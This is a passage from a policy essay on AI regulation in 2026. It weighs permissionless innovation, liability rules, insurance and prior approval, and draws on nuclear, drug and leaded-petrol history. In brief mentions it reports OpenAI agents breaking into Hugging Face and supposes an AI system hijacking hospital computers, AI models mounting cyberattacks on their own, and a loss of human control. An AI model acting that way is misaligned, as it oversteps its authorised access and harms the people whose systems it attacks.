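Supporters of permissionless innovation objected to Hassett's idea and then, more strongly, to the export controls. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* answered Hassett by pointing to the deaths that slow drug approval has caused. Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which also favors light regulation. Two days after the June 12 order, Chilson and Thierer (2026) argued in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that the government had now done something worse than license AI. They complained that officials had forced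 a company to withdraw a product used by millions because of concerns that the officials neither published nor explained. They expected companies to delay new models if this continued, because nobody could tell what would provoke the next order.

Their complaint is reasonable, but the timing of the order creates a problem for their doctrine. The Commerce Department acted after the release, as permissionless innovation recommends, and in response to a specific concern about specific models. By their standards, its mistake was not making a public case, which the burden of proof requires. It also had no law designed for the situation, so it improvised with export controls. A government that waits for problems still needs to decide in advance how it will respond to them.

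Chilson and Thierer seem to agree, since they asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. Chilson cited their article in his testimony to a House subcommittee on June 30, the day the export controls ended. The hearing's listed subject was legislative proposals to secure America's lead in technology (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"*, 2026).

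Other responses focused on the government's discretion. The newsletter essay *Leviathan Waking* compared the episode to a drug ban in an imaginary country where regulation goes from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict within weeks. In May, Londoño had defended NIST's guidelines and the voluntary agreements under which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before launch, but by July, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño thought the new approach might be worse than an FDA for AI. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits.

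Advocates also faced proposals for much stricter laws. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked the bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. After the November elections, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw room for a compromise. Members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who still said he preferred light regulation.

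A compromise of this kind would need a standard for blocking a model, and Chilson and Thierer's article doesn't propose one. Thierer's exception for extreme harms is an obvious place to start, but Congress would first have to decide whether to join its criteria with "and" or "or", and how much evidence is enough for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

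## Whether liability after harm can replace prior approval

Permissionless innovation relies heavily on the courts to deal with harm after it happens. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm (2026) argues that the threat of liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent harm, and that thousands of judges deciding real disputes learn more than a legislature guessing at future ones. His examples include a 2024 British Columbia ruling that Air Canada was negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The passenger knew what the mistake had cost and whom to sue, and the airline could easily pay, but much less of this would be true in a catastrophe.

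### How liability makes a developer take care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard account of liability in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Suppose the failure of an AI product would do $1 billion of damage, and the company has three options:

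| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $20 million | 3% | $30 million | $50 million |
| $50 million | 1% | $10 million | $60 million |

Spending $20 million is best. Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and for any harm it causes, so its own costs match the last column and it chooses $20 million. Under negligence, it pays damages only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. If that standard is $20 million, the company again chooses to spend that much, because it then owes nothing, while spending nothing would expose it to expected damages of $100 million.

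But negligence leaves the remaining $30 million of expected harm with the victims. If the product would earn the company $40 million before these costs, the company will release it under negligence, even though the total cost to society is $50 million. It would not release the product under strict liability. This matters for AI because people often disagree about both whether a company should build a model at all and how carefully it should do so. Negligence also requires a court to know how much care was appropriate, which is hard in a field with few settled safety standards.

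Strict product liability, which applies to manufacturers, is narrower than strict liability in Shavell's model because the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which appeared in a law journal in 1984, Shavell named four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

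- whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay in full for the harm they do
- whether they would actually face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while governments should directly constrain activities that involve significant hazards to health or the environment.

Knowledge is the condition that most favors liability. AI developers run the tests, see how people use their models and know what safety measures cost, while a regulator who prescribes particular measures could easily choose the wrong ones. The developers' advantage is probably smaller for catastrophic risk, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Liability also gives a company a reason to act on what it knows only if the company expects to pay damages.

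**Ability to pay.** Suppose the company in the table is worth only $150 million. It can't pay more than it has, so its expected damages are $15 million instead of $100 million if it takes no care. Spending $20 million on care would reduce expected damages to $4.5 million but bring its total expected cost to $24.5 million. The company therefore spends nothing, although care would have saved society $50 million. A negligence rule works slightly better, because a company that takes due care owes no damages. A company worth $250 million would take due care under negligence but not under strict liability.

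A catastrophe could cause more damage than even the leading AI companies could pay for. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed 10 million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay 1 percent of that. If a safety measure costing $5 billion lowered the chance of the pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, it would reduce society's expected loss by $100 billion but the company's expected damages by only $1 billion. A company that considered only its liability would not buy the measure, even though the benefits are 20 times the cost. Real executives may do more because they also care about their reputations and their own lives, but they would have those motives without any liability law.

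Victims may not sue even when the threat of a suit would prevent a lot of harm. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident that would do $100 of harm is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1 percent. Suing would cost the victim $200, so the victim won't sue and the injurer has no reason to spend the dollar.

Victims of a large catastrophe might not be able to show who caused it. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50 percent. If terrorists designed a pathogen with one of five similar AI models and nobody could tell which, the probability for each developer would be 20 percent and none would pay. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which each developer would pay 20 percent of the damages. That would give all five a reason to be careful, though damages beyond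 what a developer could pay would add no further incentive.

Proportional liability doesn't deter developers from risking extinction, because no one would be left to sue. Expected damages from extinction are zero whether its probability is one in a million or one in ten. Extinction would destroy the developer's business with or without liability, so liability gives the developer no further reason for caution. A permanent loss of human control might leave people alive but without courts that could enforce a judgment.

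Liability is usually cheaper to administer than prior approval, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check companies that may never harm anyone. Lawsuits are still expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Liability has less of an advantage for frontier models, because only a few companies train them and a regulator could inspect them all. Hawaii's SB 2572 would have been much more expensive to run than a system limited to frontier models, because it required proof of safety for every AI product.

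Liability therefore looks weak as the only protection against an AI catastrophe, mainly because companies couldn't pay for the damage and, in the worst case, nobody could sue. This supports some direct regulation but not necessarily prior approval, since a government could instead require particular tests, security measures or audits. Chisholm leaves room for such rules. He says lawmakers who want to act before anyone is hurt should name the danger, show why existing law falls short and tailor the remedy to the danger. Companies' limited ability to pay is a good reason to think existing law falls short here.

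### Insurance and damages for near misses

One proposed fix is to make developers buy insurance for harm they couldn't pay for themselves. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe how careful a company is, it can charge a premium equal to the expected damages. The company worth $150 million would then pay $100 million for full coverage if it took no care, but only $30 million if it spent $20 million on care, so it would spend the $20 million. If it couldn't afford coverage, it couldn't release the product, so compulsory insurance would work as a kind of prior approval by insurers.

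Liability insurance encourages care only if insurers can judge the risk. When they can't see how careful a company is, the premium doesn't reward care, and the company has less reason to take it once insured. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to price from. They can go bankrupt, too. No insurer could pay for $100 trillion in harm, and a policy capped at $10 billion would leave nearly all of it uncovered.

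In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that companies should pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. Courts usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement. He would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

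Suppose an AI system hijacks a hospital's computers and does $10 million of damage. If one in 1,000 such incidents would lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the court adds $1 billion to the hospital's compensation. A developer who expects awards like this has a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though nobody could collect damages for it afterward.

The idea is clever, but a court would have to know how often such incidents turn into catastrophes. If one in 100 did, the award should be $10 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. Weil's supporters could fairly reply that a regulator has to make a similar guess when deciding how strict to be. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, and in this example they are 100 times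 as large.

Weil's proposal also depends on limited failures happening before a disaster and on victims finding out about them. If an AI system nearly causes a disaster but injures nobody, usually nobody has a claim, and a company facing a $1 billion penalty has a strong reason to hide what happened. A small company might also be unable to pay the penalty, so the proposal depends on the insurance too.

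### Sacks's reply to the AI companies

Liability became part of the argument over slowing AI development in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in an essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House AI czar until March, told the companies to go ahead and slow down on their own. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told them to stop pretending that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (quoted in Talking Points Memo, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers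 to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Sacks has some reason to worry that approval would protect companies from lawsuits. In the United States, patients can still sue the makers of approved brand-name medicines, but federal law blocks most state-law claims over medical devices with full premarket approval. Companies might well ask for similar protection in exchange for accepting an AI regulator. But Congress could require approval and leave liability in place.

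Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) assumes that regulators know too little about the risk and that companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Under these conditions, either liability or regulation could be the better system, but using both is generally better than using one. Sacks therefore has a good argument against letting companies escape liability by getting approval, but a much weaker one against approval itself.

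He was also relying on unsettled law. Chisholm notes that American courts are still weighing product-liability claims against AI makers. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who is no admirer of Sacks, agreed that liability was a key issue, but for a different reason. He thinks big technology companies have grown by imposing costs on other people without paying for them. Some senators want to go further than existing law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

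### The European rules from December 2026

Constantin is only partly right to describe Europe as having already made the choice that Sacks prefers, because the European Union has strengthened product liability but also kept its AI Act. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, points out that the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose AI on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information from companies and fine them.

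The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the new liability rules, which cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. This partly answers the Wingspread participants' complaint that the cause of an injury is hard to prove. A company also can't reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the damage, which could matter when someone misuses a model.

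The directive is less suited to catastrophic risk. A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defense might cover the unexpected behavior that people fear from frontier models. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a separate scheme, but that doesn't make the company more careful beforehand.

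Harm during testing may also fall outside the rules, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face probably couldn't have claimed under the new directive even if it had been in force, since only natural persons can recover damages, and the directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. Hugging Face might still have a claim under national law.

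The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted the new rules to cover testing and development, while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

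### Wildavsky's complaint about tort law

Wildavsky, whose preference for resilience recurs throughout the case for permissionless innovation, distrusted strict liability, which Europe has now extended to software. In a chapter of *Searching for Safety* written with Daniel Polisar, he argued that tort law, the law of injuries, used to be a form of resilience. Courts waited for harm, asked who was at fault and fitted the remedy to the case. He thought strict liability had made the law "mostly anticipatory", because companies now had to guard against lawsuits in advance, much as they would against a regulator's penalties. Short recounts that Wildavsky blamed this change for unnecessary medical tests, for useful products that companies kept off the market, and for insurance that small towns couldn't afford.

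Shavell's model supports part of this complaint. Companies that have to pay for harm they didn't cause may take too much care or give up a worthwhile activity. But returning to negligence wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. When courts misjudge how careful people were, people tend to take extra care under negligence to avoid being found liable. Wildavsky's own example of unnecessary medical tests shows this, since American malpractice law is mostly based on negligence. Short also doubted that the older law deserved such praise. He cited a historian who blamed it for much of the callousness of the nineteenth century, and he thought tort law still did little to deter companies from causing injuries that appear only years later.

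Wildavsky's complaint about anticipation also applies to liability, which reduces accidents largely because companies try to predict harm and spend money to prevent it. People who prefer liability to precaution can reply that it is better for companies to do this than for regulators, because companies usually know more about their products and can decide for themselves which precautions are worth the cost. That is a good reply for most products, but deterring an AI catastrophe would probably require strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages many times larger than the harm. Liability that severe would keep some useful products off the market, as prior approval does.

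## What precaution has cost in past technologies

Economists have closely studied how much people lose when rules keep useful medicines and nuclear power off the market. More and Thierer both cite these examples when they argue against strict AI rules. The economists' research supports Sunstein's premise that precautions create risks of their own, and it suggests that some precautions have killed more people than they saved. Defenders of precaution cite other cases, in which people died while governments waited for proof of harm.

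### Japan's reactor closures

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Power companies replaced the lost electricity mostly with imported coal, gas and oil, at a higher price. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, tested whether people died because they heated their homes less.

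Electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others. By the end of 2014 they had risen 38 percent around Tokyo, where reactors had supplied 28 percent of the power, but only 15 percent in Chugoku, where reactors had supplied 3 percent. Companies also needed government permission for each increase, so prices jumped at different times in different places. These differences helped the economists separate the effect of price from whatever else changed across Japan after the disaster.

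In monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014, households cut their electricity use by about 3 percent for every 10 percent increase in price. A day below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.7 percent, and freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more. In milder weather, the price made no clear difference to deaths. This makes the result more convincing, because stress or disruption after the disaster would probably have raised deaths in mild weather too.

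The economists attribute 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the economists estimate more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

Neidell and colleagues' claim that the higher prices killed more people than the accident depends on their nationwide estimate of 4,500 deaths, because their estimate for the 21 cities, 1,280, is slightly below the combined total of 1,362 for radiation and evacuation. The nationwide estimate assumes that the rest of Japan has the same temperatures as those cities and responds to prices in the same way. But freezing weather varies widely across Japan. In their data, Sapporo has about 2,000 freezing hours a year and the cities around Tokyo have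 43.

The accident is also the wrong comparison for judging the closures, which could prevent only later accidents. The right comparison is with the deaths people should have expected from running the reactors. The estimate of 4,500 deaths in four years is about 1,100 a year. If every accident killed as many people as Fukushima, Japan would need to have one about every 15 months for the closures to save lives, which is far more often than anyone expects. If an accident killed 100,000 people, one every 90 years would be enough. So the closures probably cost lives on balance, unless an accident much worse than Fukushima was fairly likely. (This counts only deaths. It leaves out the land that people had to abandon, which favors closing the reactors, and air pollution from fossil fuels, which favors keeping them.)

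### Germany's phase-out

After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut almost half of its nuclear reactors and planned to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that the phase-out cost Germany about $12 billion a year, according to *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Over 70 percent of this cost came from 1,100 additional deaths a year, which they attributed to pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. They thought the total far exceeded even high estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal.

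These figures are uncertain. The economists lowered their cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version published in 2022. The death estimate comes from models of how pollution spreads and how much it harms people, because doctors cannot identify which patients the additional coal smoke killed. The original cost estimate also depends on valuing each death at about $7.6 million.

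In both countries, most of the harm came from what replaced nuclear power. Germany could have avoided many of the deaths by closing its coal plants before its reactors. The two studies are therefore strong evidence against considering only the dangers of reactors, but much weaker evidence against comparing those dangers with the dangers of coal. They also concern reactors that were already running. Neidell and colleagues point out that a new plant is expensive to build, so the loss from refusing permission for one may be much smaller than the loss from closing an old one.

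### The 1962 drug law

Around 1960, thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide. In 1962 Congress responded with amendments that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first major estimate of what the amendments cost.

Peltzman modeled how many new drugs companies introduced each year before 1962 and used the model to predict how many they would have introduced afterward without the amendments. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the FDA, gives the prediction as 41 a year. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16. He then compared what consumers gained from avoiding ineffective drugs with what they lost because effective ones never reached the market. According to Reason's *Spotlight*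 (1976), a sympathetic profile, he put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death, and found that the share of new drugs that were ineffective had not fallen.

The number of new drugs fell suddenly after 1962 and fell less in other countries, so the FDA's argument that researchers had run out of easy discoveries is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. The number of drugs is also a poor measure of what patients lost. Average sales per new drug rose after 1962, which suggests that many of the drugs that never reached the market were minor.

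Peltzman's study also estimated only the cost of adding a second requirement and enforcing the law more strictly, not the cost of prior approval itself, because the FDA already had to review the safety of new drugs before 1962. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an argument that the 1962 amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster and have caused deaths for six decades. The first claim is largely right, partly because the older safety review had already kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety until reports of deformities arrived from Europe.

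Britain released drugs sooner than the United States did and relied more on monitoring them afterward. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, reports that studies comparing the two countries mostly favored Britain and found American drugs no safer. He didn't consider these studies definitive, and he thought they gave regulators little practical guidance because they didn't show which dangers testing catches and which only monitoring can find.

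The best recent evidence on delay comes from the COVID-19 vaccines. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that accelerated approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for both health and the economy. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unsafe or useless ones that the FDA doesn't control. But the FDA still required prior approval in 2020, and it authorized the vaccines after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. The evidence on medicines is therefore much stronger for faster approval, and for monitoring drugs after release, than for letting companies sell them without any review.

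### How many false alarms were false

If precaution often leads governments to restrict harmless things, there should be many examples. The European Environment Agency looked for some while preparing a 2001 report on hazards that governments had recognized too late. It invited industry representatives to suggest cases, but none was suitable. The report's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes a more systematic search.

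Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions and found that four were false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that it didn't exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
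| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms didn't restrict a product. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return and do more damage than it did. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and suspended the program. The other two false alarms led to warning labels on saccharin and slow FDA approval of irradiated food.

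The count is useful because it shows that critics often called a danger imaginary when it was real or when nobody yet knew. But Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their sample contains only cases that critics had complained about, so four in 88 is not the error rate of precaution. And if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and over-regulated, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

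Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the count in a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) raised a related objection to that version in *Regulatory False Positives*. He argues that they labeled uncertain risks as real on weak grounds, in some cases by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

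The count also measures only whether a danger was real, while Sunstein and Wildavsky ask whether the precaution did more harm than good, which can happen even when the danger is real. The list correctly includes aflatoxin as a real risk, but Sunstein's complaint was that Europe's limit on it would save few lives and badly hurt African exporters. Similarly, nuclear power would not count as a false alarm even if every reactor closure had led to deaths.

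### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is among the clearest cases of a government waiting too long. In the early 1920s General Motors needed an additive to stop its new engine from knocking, and its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose a lead compound. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust from car exhausts would be a "serious menace to the public health". Midgley admitted that the company had no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would have almost no detectable lead.

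In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory that made tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, began to hallucinate, and five soon died. At least six more died at two other sites. At a government conference the next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He had earlier said that nobody should introduce the additive without "absolute proof" that it was safe for the public. This was the strong form of the precautionary principle, about 70 years before the Wingspread meeting.

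For decades, almost all the research on leaded petrol came from the industry that sold it. Governments began to phase it out only in the 1970s, when it was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and Europe. European countries finished between 1998 and 2005, and nearly all other countries had done so by 2012. Even low levels of lead reduce children's intelligence and attention, mostly permanently, and researchers have found no safe level. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that from 1976 average blood-lead levels in the United States fell closely in line with the use of lead in petrol. This is good evidence that petrol was a major source, though nobody can say exactly which children it harmed or by how much.

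Precaution would have sacrificed little in this case, because an alcohol additive worked as well and experts at the time thought it was cleaner, though it was likely to be much less profitable. Henderson demanded absolute proof of safety, which was more than he needed to ask for. Under the weak form of the principle, the workers' deaths and lead's long record as a poison would have been reason enough to use alcohol while someone independent studied the exhaust. The case is also a problem for Wildavsky, who expected people to learn from their errors. Hundreds of millions of people were exposed to the lead, but for decades hardly anyone outside the industry studied its effects on them.

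### Losses that nobody sees

Since nobody can say which patients a missing drug would have saved, nobody complains to the FDA on their behalf. But if the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims may appear on television and before Congress. Critics of precaution reasonably conclude that regulators have too little reason to worry about delay. Pollution deaths are hard to see for similar reasons. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* quotes Jarvis and his colleagues on the "relatively limited public understanding" of how much harm local air pollution does.

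But the people whom a precaution saves are just as hard to identify. Midgley also developed the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, which governments agreed in 1987 to limit. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that this action prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. None of the people spared can know it. Damage to the ozone layer is also one of the 88 alleged false alarms on Hansen and Tickner's list. When a precaution prevents harm, people may conclude that there was never any danger.

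Researchers can estimate some of these losses with a good comparison. Peltzman compared the years before and after a law, and other economists compared the United States with Britain. Atmospheric scientists could calculate what more CFCs would have done because they understood the chemistry. But if every country restricts a product before anyone has used it, researchers have no such comparison, and the restriction prevents people from finding out whether the product was dangerous.

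Each side also picks cases that support its view. The European Environment Agency's first volume consists entirely of warnings that governments ignored. In 1980, Clark complained that historians of risk had studied serious dangers that people recognized late but not restrictions on harmless things. Critics of regulation have since filled part of this gap, but mostly with restrictions they already suspected were harmful. Nobody has taken a random sample of regulatory decisions and followed the products that regulators allowed alongside those they restricted. Without such a study, neither side's list of disasters can show which kind of mistake is more common or does more harm overall.

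### Harms without a precedent

All of these studies concern harms that left society able to change its policies. Japan restarted a reactor in August 2015, the FDA can approve a drug it has delayed, and governments eventually took lead out of petrol. Such changes didn't undo the deaths or the damage to children, but they limited how many more people suffered. The researchers also knew roughly what people would use instead, such as coal in place of uranium or alcohol in place of lead.

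Neidell and colleagues could analyze about 2,000 monthly observations, and Peltzman had years of drug approvals from before and after the law he studied. There is no similar record for catastrophic AI risk. An economist who used the same methods to study a pause in AI development might measure the delay to new products fairly well, but she would have no past catastrophes from which to estimate how many lives the pause saved. If she entered that benefit as zero, the pause would appear purely harmful, however dangerous the technology was.

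The chance of a rare accident is difficult to estimate even for machines that engineers understand well. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 report on American reactors that put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. For a country with 54 reactors, as Japan had in 2011, that would mean an accident somewhere between every five years and every 460 years. The estimate also left out human error, which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

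## The argument that AI safety rules cost more than they prevent

Reactor closures and drug laws have given economists decades of data. AI safety laws are too new for that, so people who think these laws cost more than they prevent have to argue mostly from what they expect to happen. Stated generally, their argument has four premises:

1. AI will bring very large benefits, including medical ones, so people will die if it arrives later.
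2. Safety rules would delay it substantially.
3. The rules would reduce the risk of a catastrophe only slightly.
4. The rules would create dangers of their own by concentrating power, weakening open research and helping foreign rivals.

Few opponents of regulation defend all four. The best-known opponents rely on different premises, so a good answer to one may not address another.

### Andreessen on lives lost to delay

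Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, expects AI to reduce deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, but he doesn't estimate how many deaths it would prevent or how long any particular rule would delay it.

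Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Hardly anyone wants to slow medical AI, but a pause in training general-purpose models would probably slow it anyway, because medical researchers use those models too. Andreessen has less of an answer to the second question, because he denies the danger instead of weighing it against the benefits. He argues in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) that AI won't destroy the world, and his manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names for a campaign against technology.

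The manifesto contains a better argument, although Andreessen uses it to praise markets. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value. If a rule makes a company drop a product that would have earned it $10 million, society may therefore lose $500 million. This multiplier applies only to products that a rule delays or prevents, not to money spent on paperwork. Because liability is limited, companies also bear only a small part of the harm in a catastrophe, so they have too little reason to prevent one.

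### The nuclear analogy

Andreessen wrongly says people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power. German officials developed it to address air pollution. Thierer uses the nuclear example more carefully in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. He calls nuclear power the "ultimate example" of an industry that precaution has essentially regulated out of existence, and he compares that regulation to proposals to limit computing power, which he describes as a "war on computation". The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* suggests that if nuclear power had kept growing, climate change might never have become a problem.

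Thierer exaggerates. Reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, though utilities have built few new ones for decades. The analogy is a useful warning that rules can make a technology too expensive to build. But Just Security points out that the Fukushima disaster caused support for nuclear power to plummet worldwide and led Japan to halt its plans for new reactors. A rule that prevented the accident would have helped the nuclear industry greatly.

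In the interview *Regulating AI* (2024), the AEI writer James Pethokoukis put a similar argument about AI to the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell. He suggested that early safety rules may be the more pro-innovation choice because they might prevent a disaster that would provoke much harsher rules. Howell answered that this assumes regulators know what to guard against. Fukushima is a difficult case for her argument, since a tsunami was a foreseeable danger on that coast.

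### Howell on harms that nobody can list

Howell wrote the 2024 paper in which AEI favored rules for particular uses of AI. She thinks the European Union's AI Act is wrong to borrow the practice of testing for expected risks before a product goes on sale from the regulation of medicines. She accepts that this may work for older AI systems, which engineers built for known purposes. But people can put a generative model such as ChatGPT to uses its developer never considered, and developers can't test for harms that nobody has thought of. Her argument doesn't depend on AI being safe or having enormous benefits.

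Howell (2024) concludes in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that insurance and other forms of redress are more promising than trying to manage every risk beforehand. In an interview, she gives the example of early rules that required a man with a flag to walk in front of a car. Legislators were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control. Pedestrians learned to watch for the man with the flag, so they weren't ready for fast cars once he was no longer there.

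Howell is right that regulators will miss some harms, but that is no reason to ignore the ones people have already named, such as help with biological weapons. Developers can test for those. A company that can shut its model down and must report serious incidents also has what Wildavsky would probably have called resilience, because it is better prepared for a danger nobody predicted.

She also recommends waiting for more information and keeping legal tools ready in case of disaster. She cites a Stanford count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI. That count is reassuring about everyday harms, but it is very weak evidence about rare and very large ones. Waiting is also risky when a technology improves quickly. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency kept predicting solar power would level off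 while it grew by roughly 25 percent a year, a rate that doubles an industry's size about every three years.

### Howard on concentrated power

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, starts from almost the opposite assumption to Andreessen's, that AI might become the most powerful technology in history, and argues that this is why licensing would be dangerous. He was responding to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licenses to develop them. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

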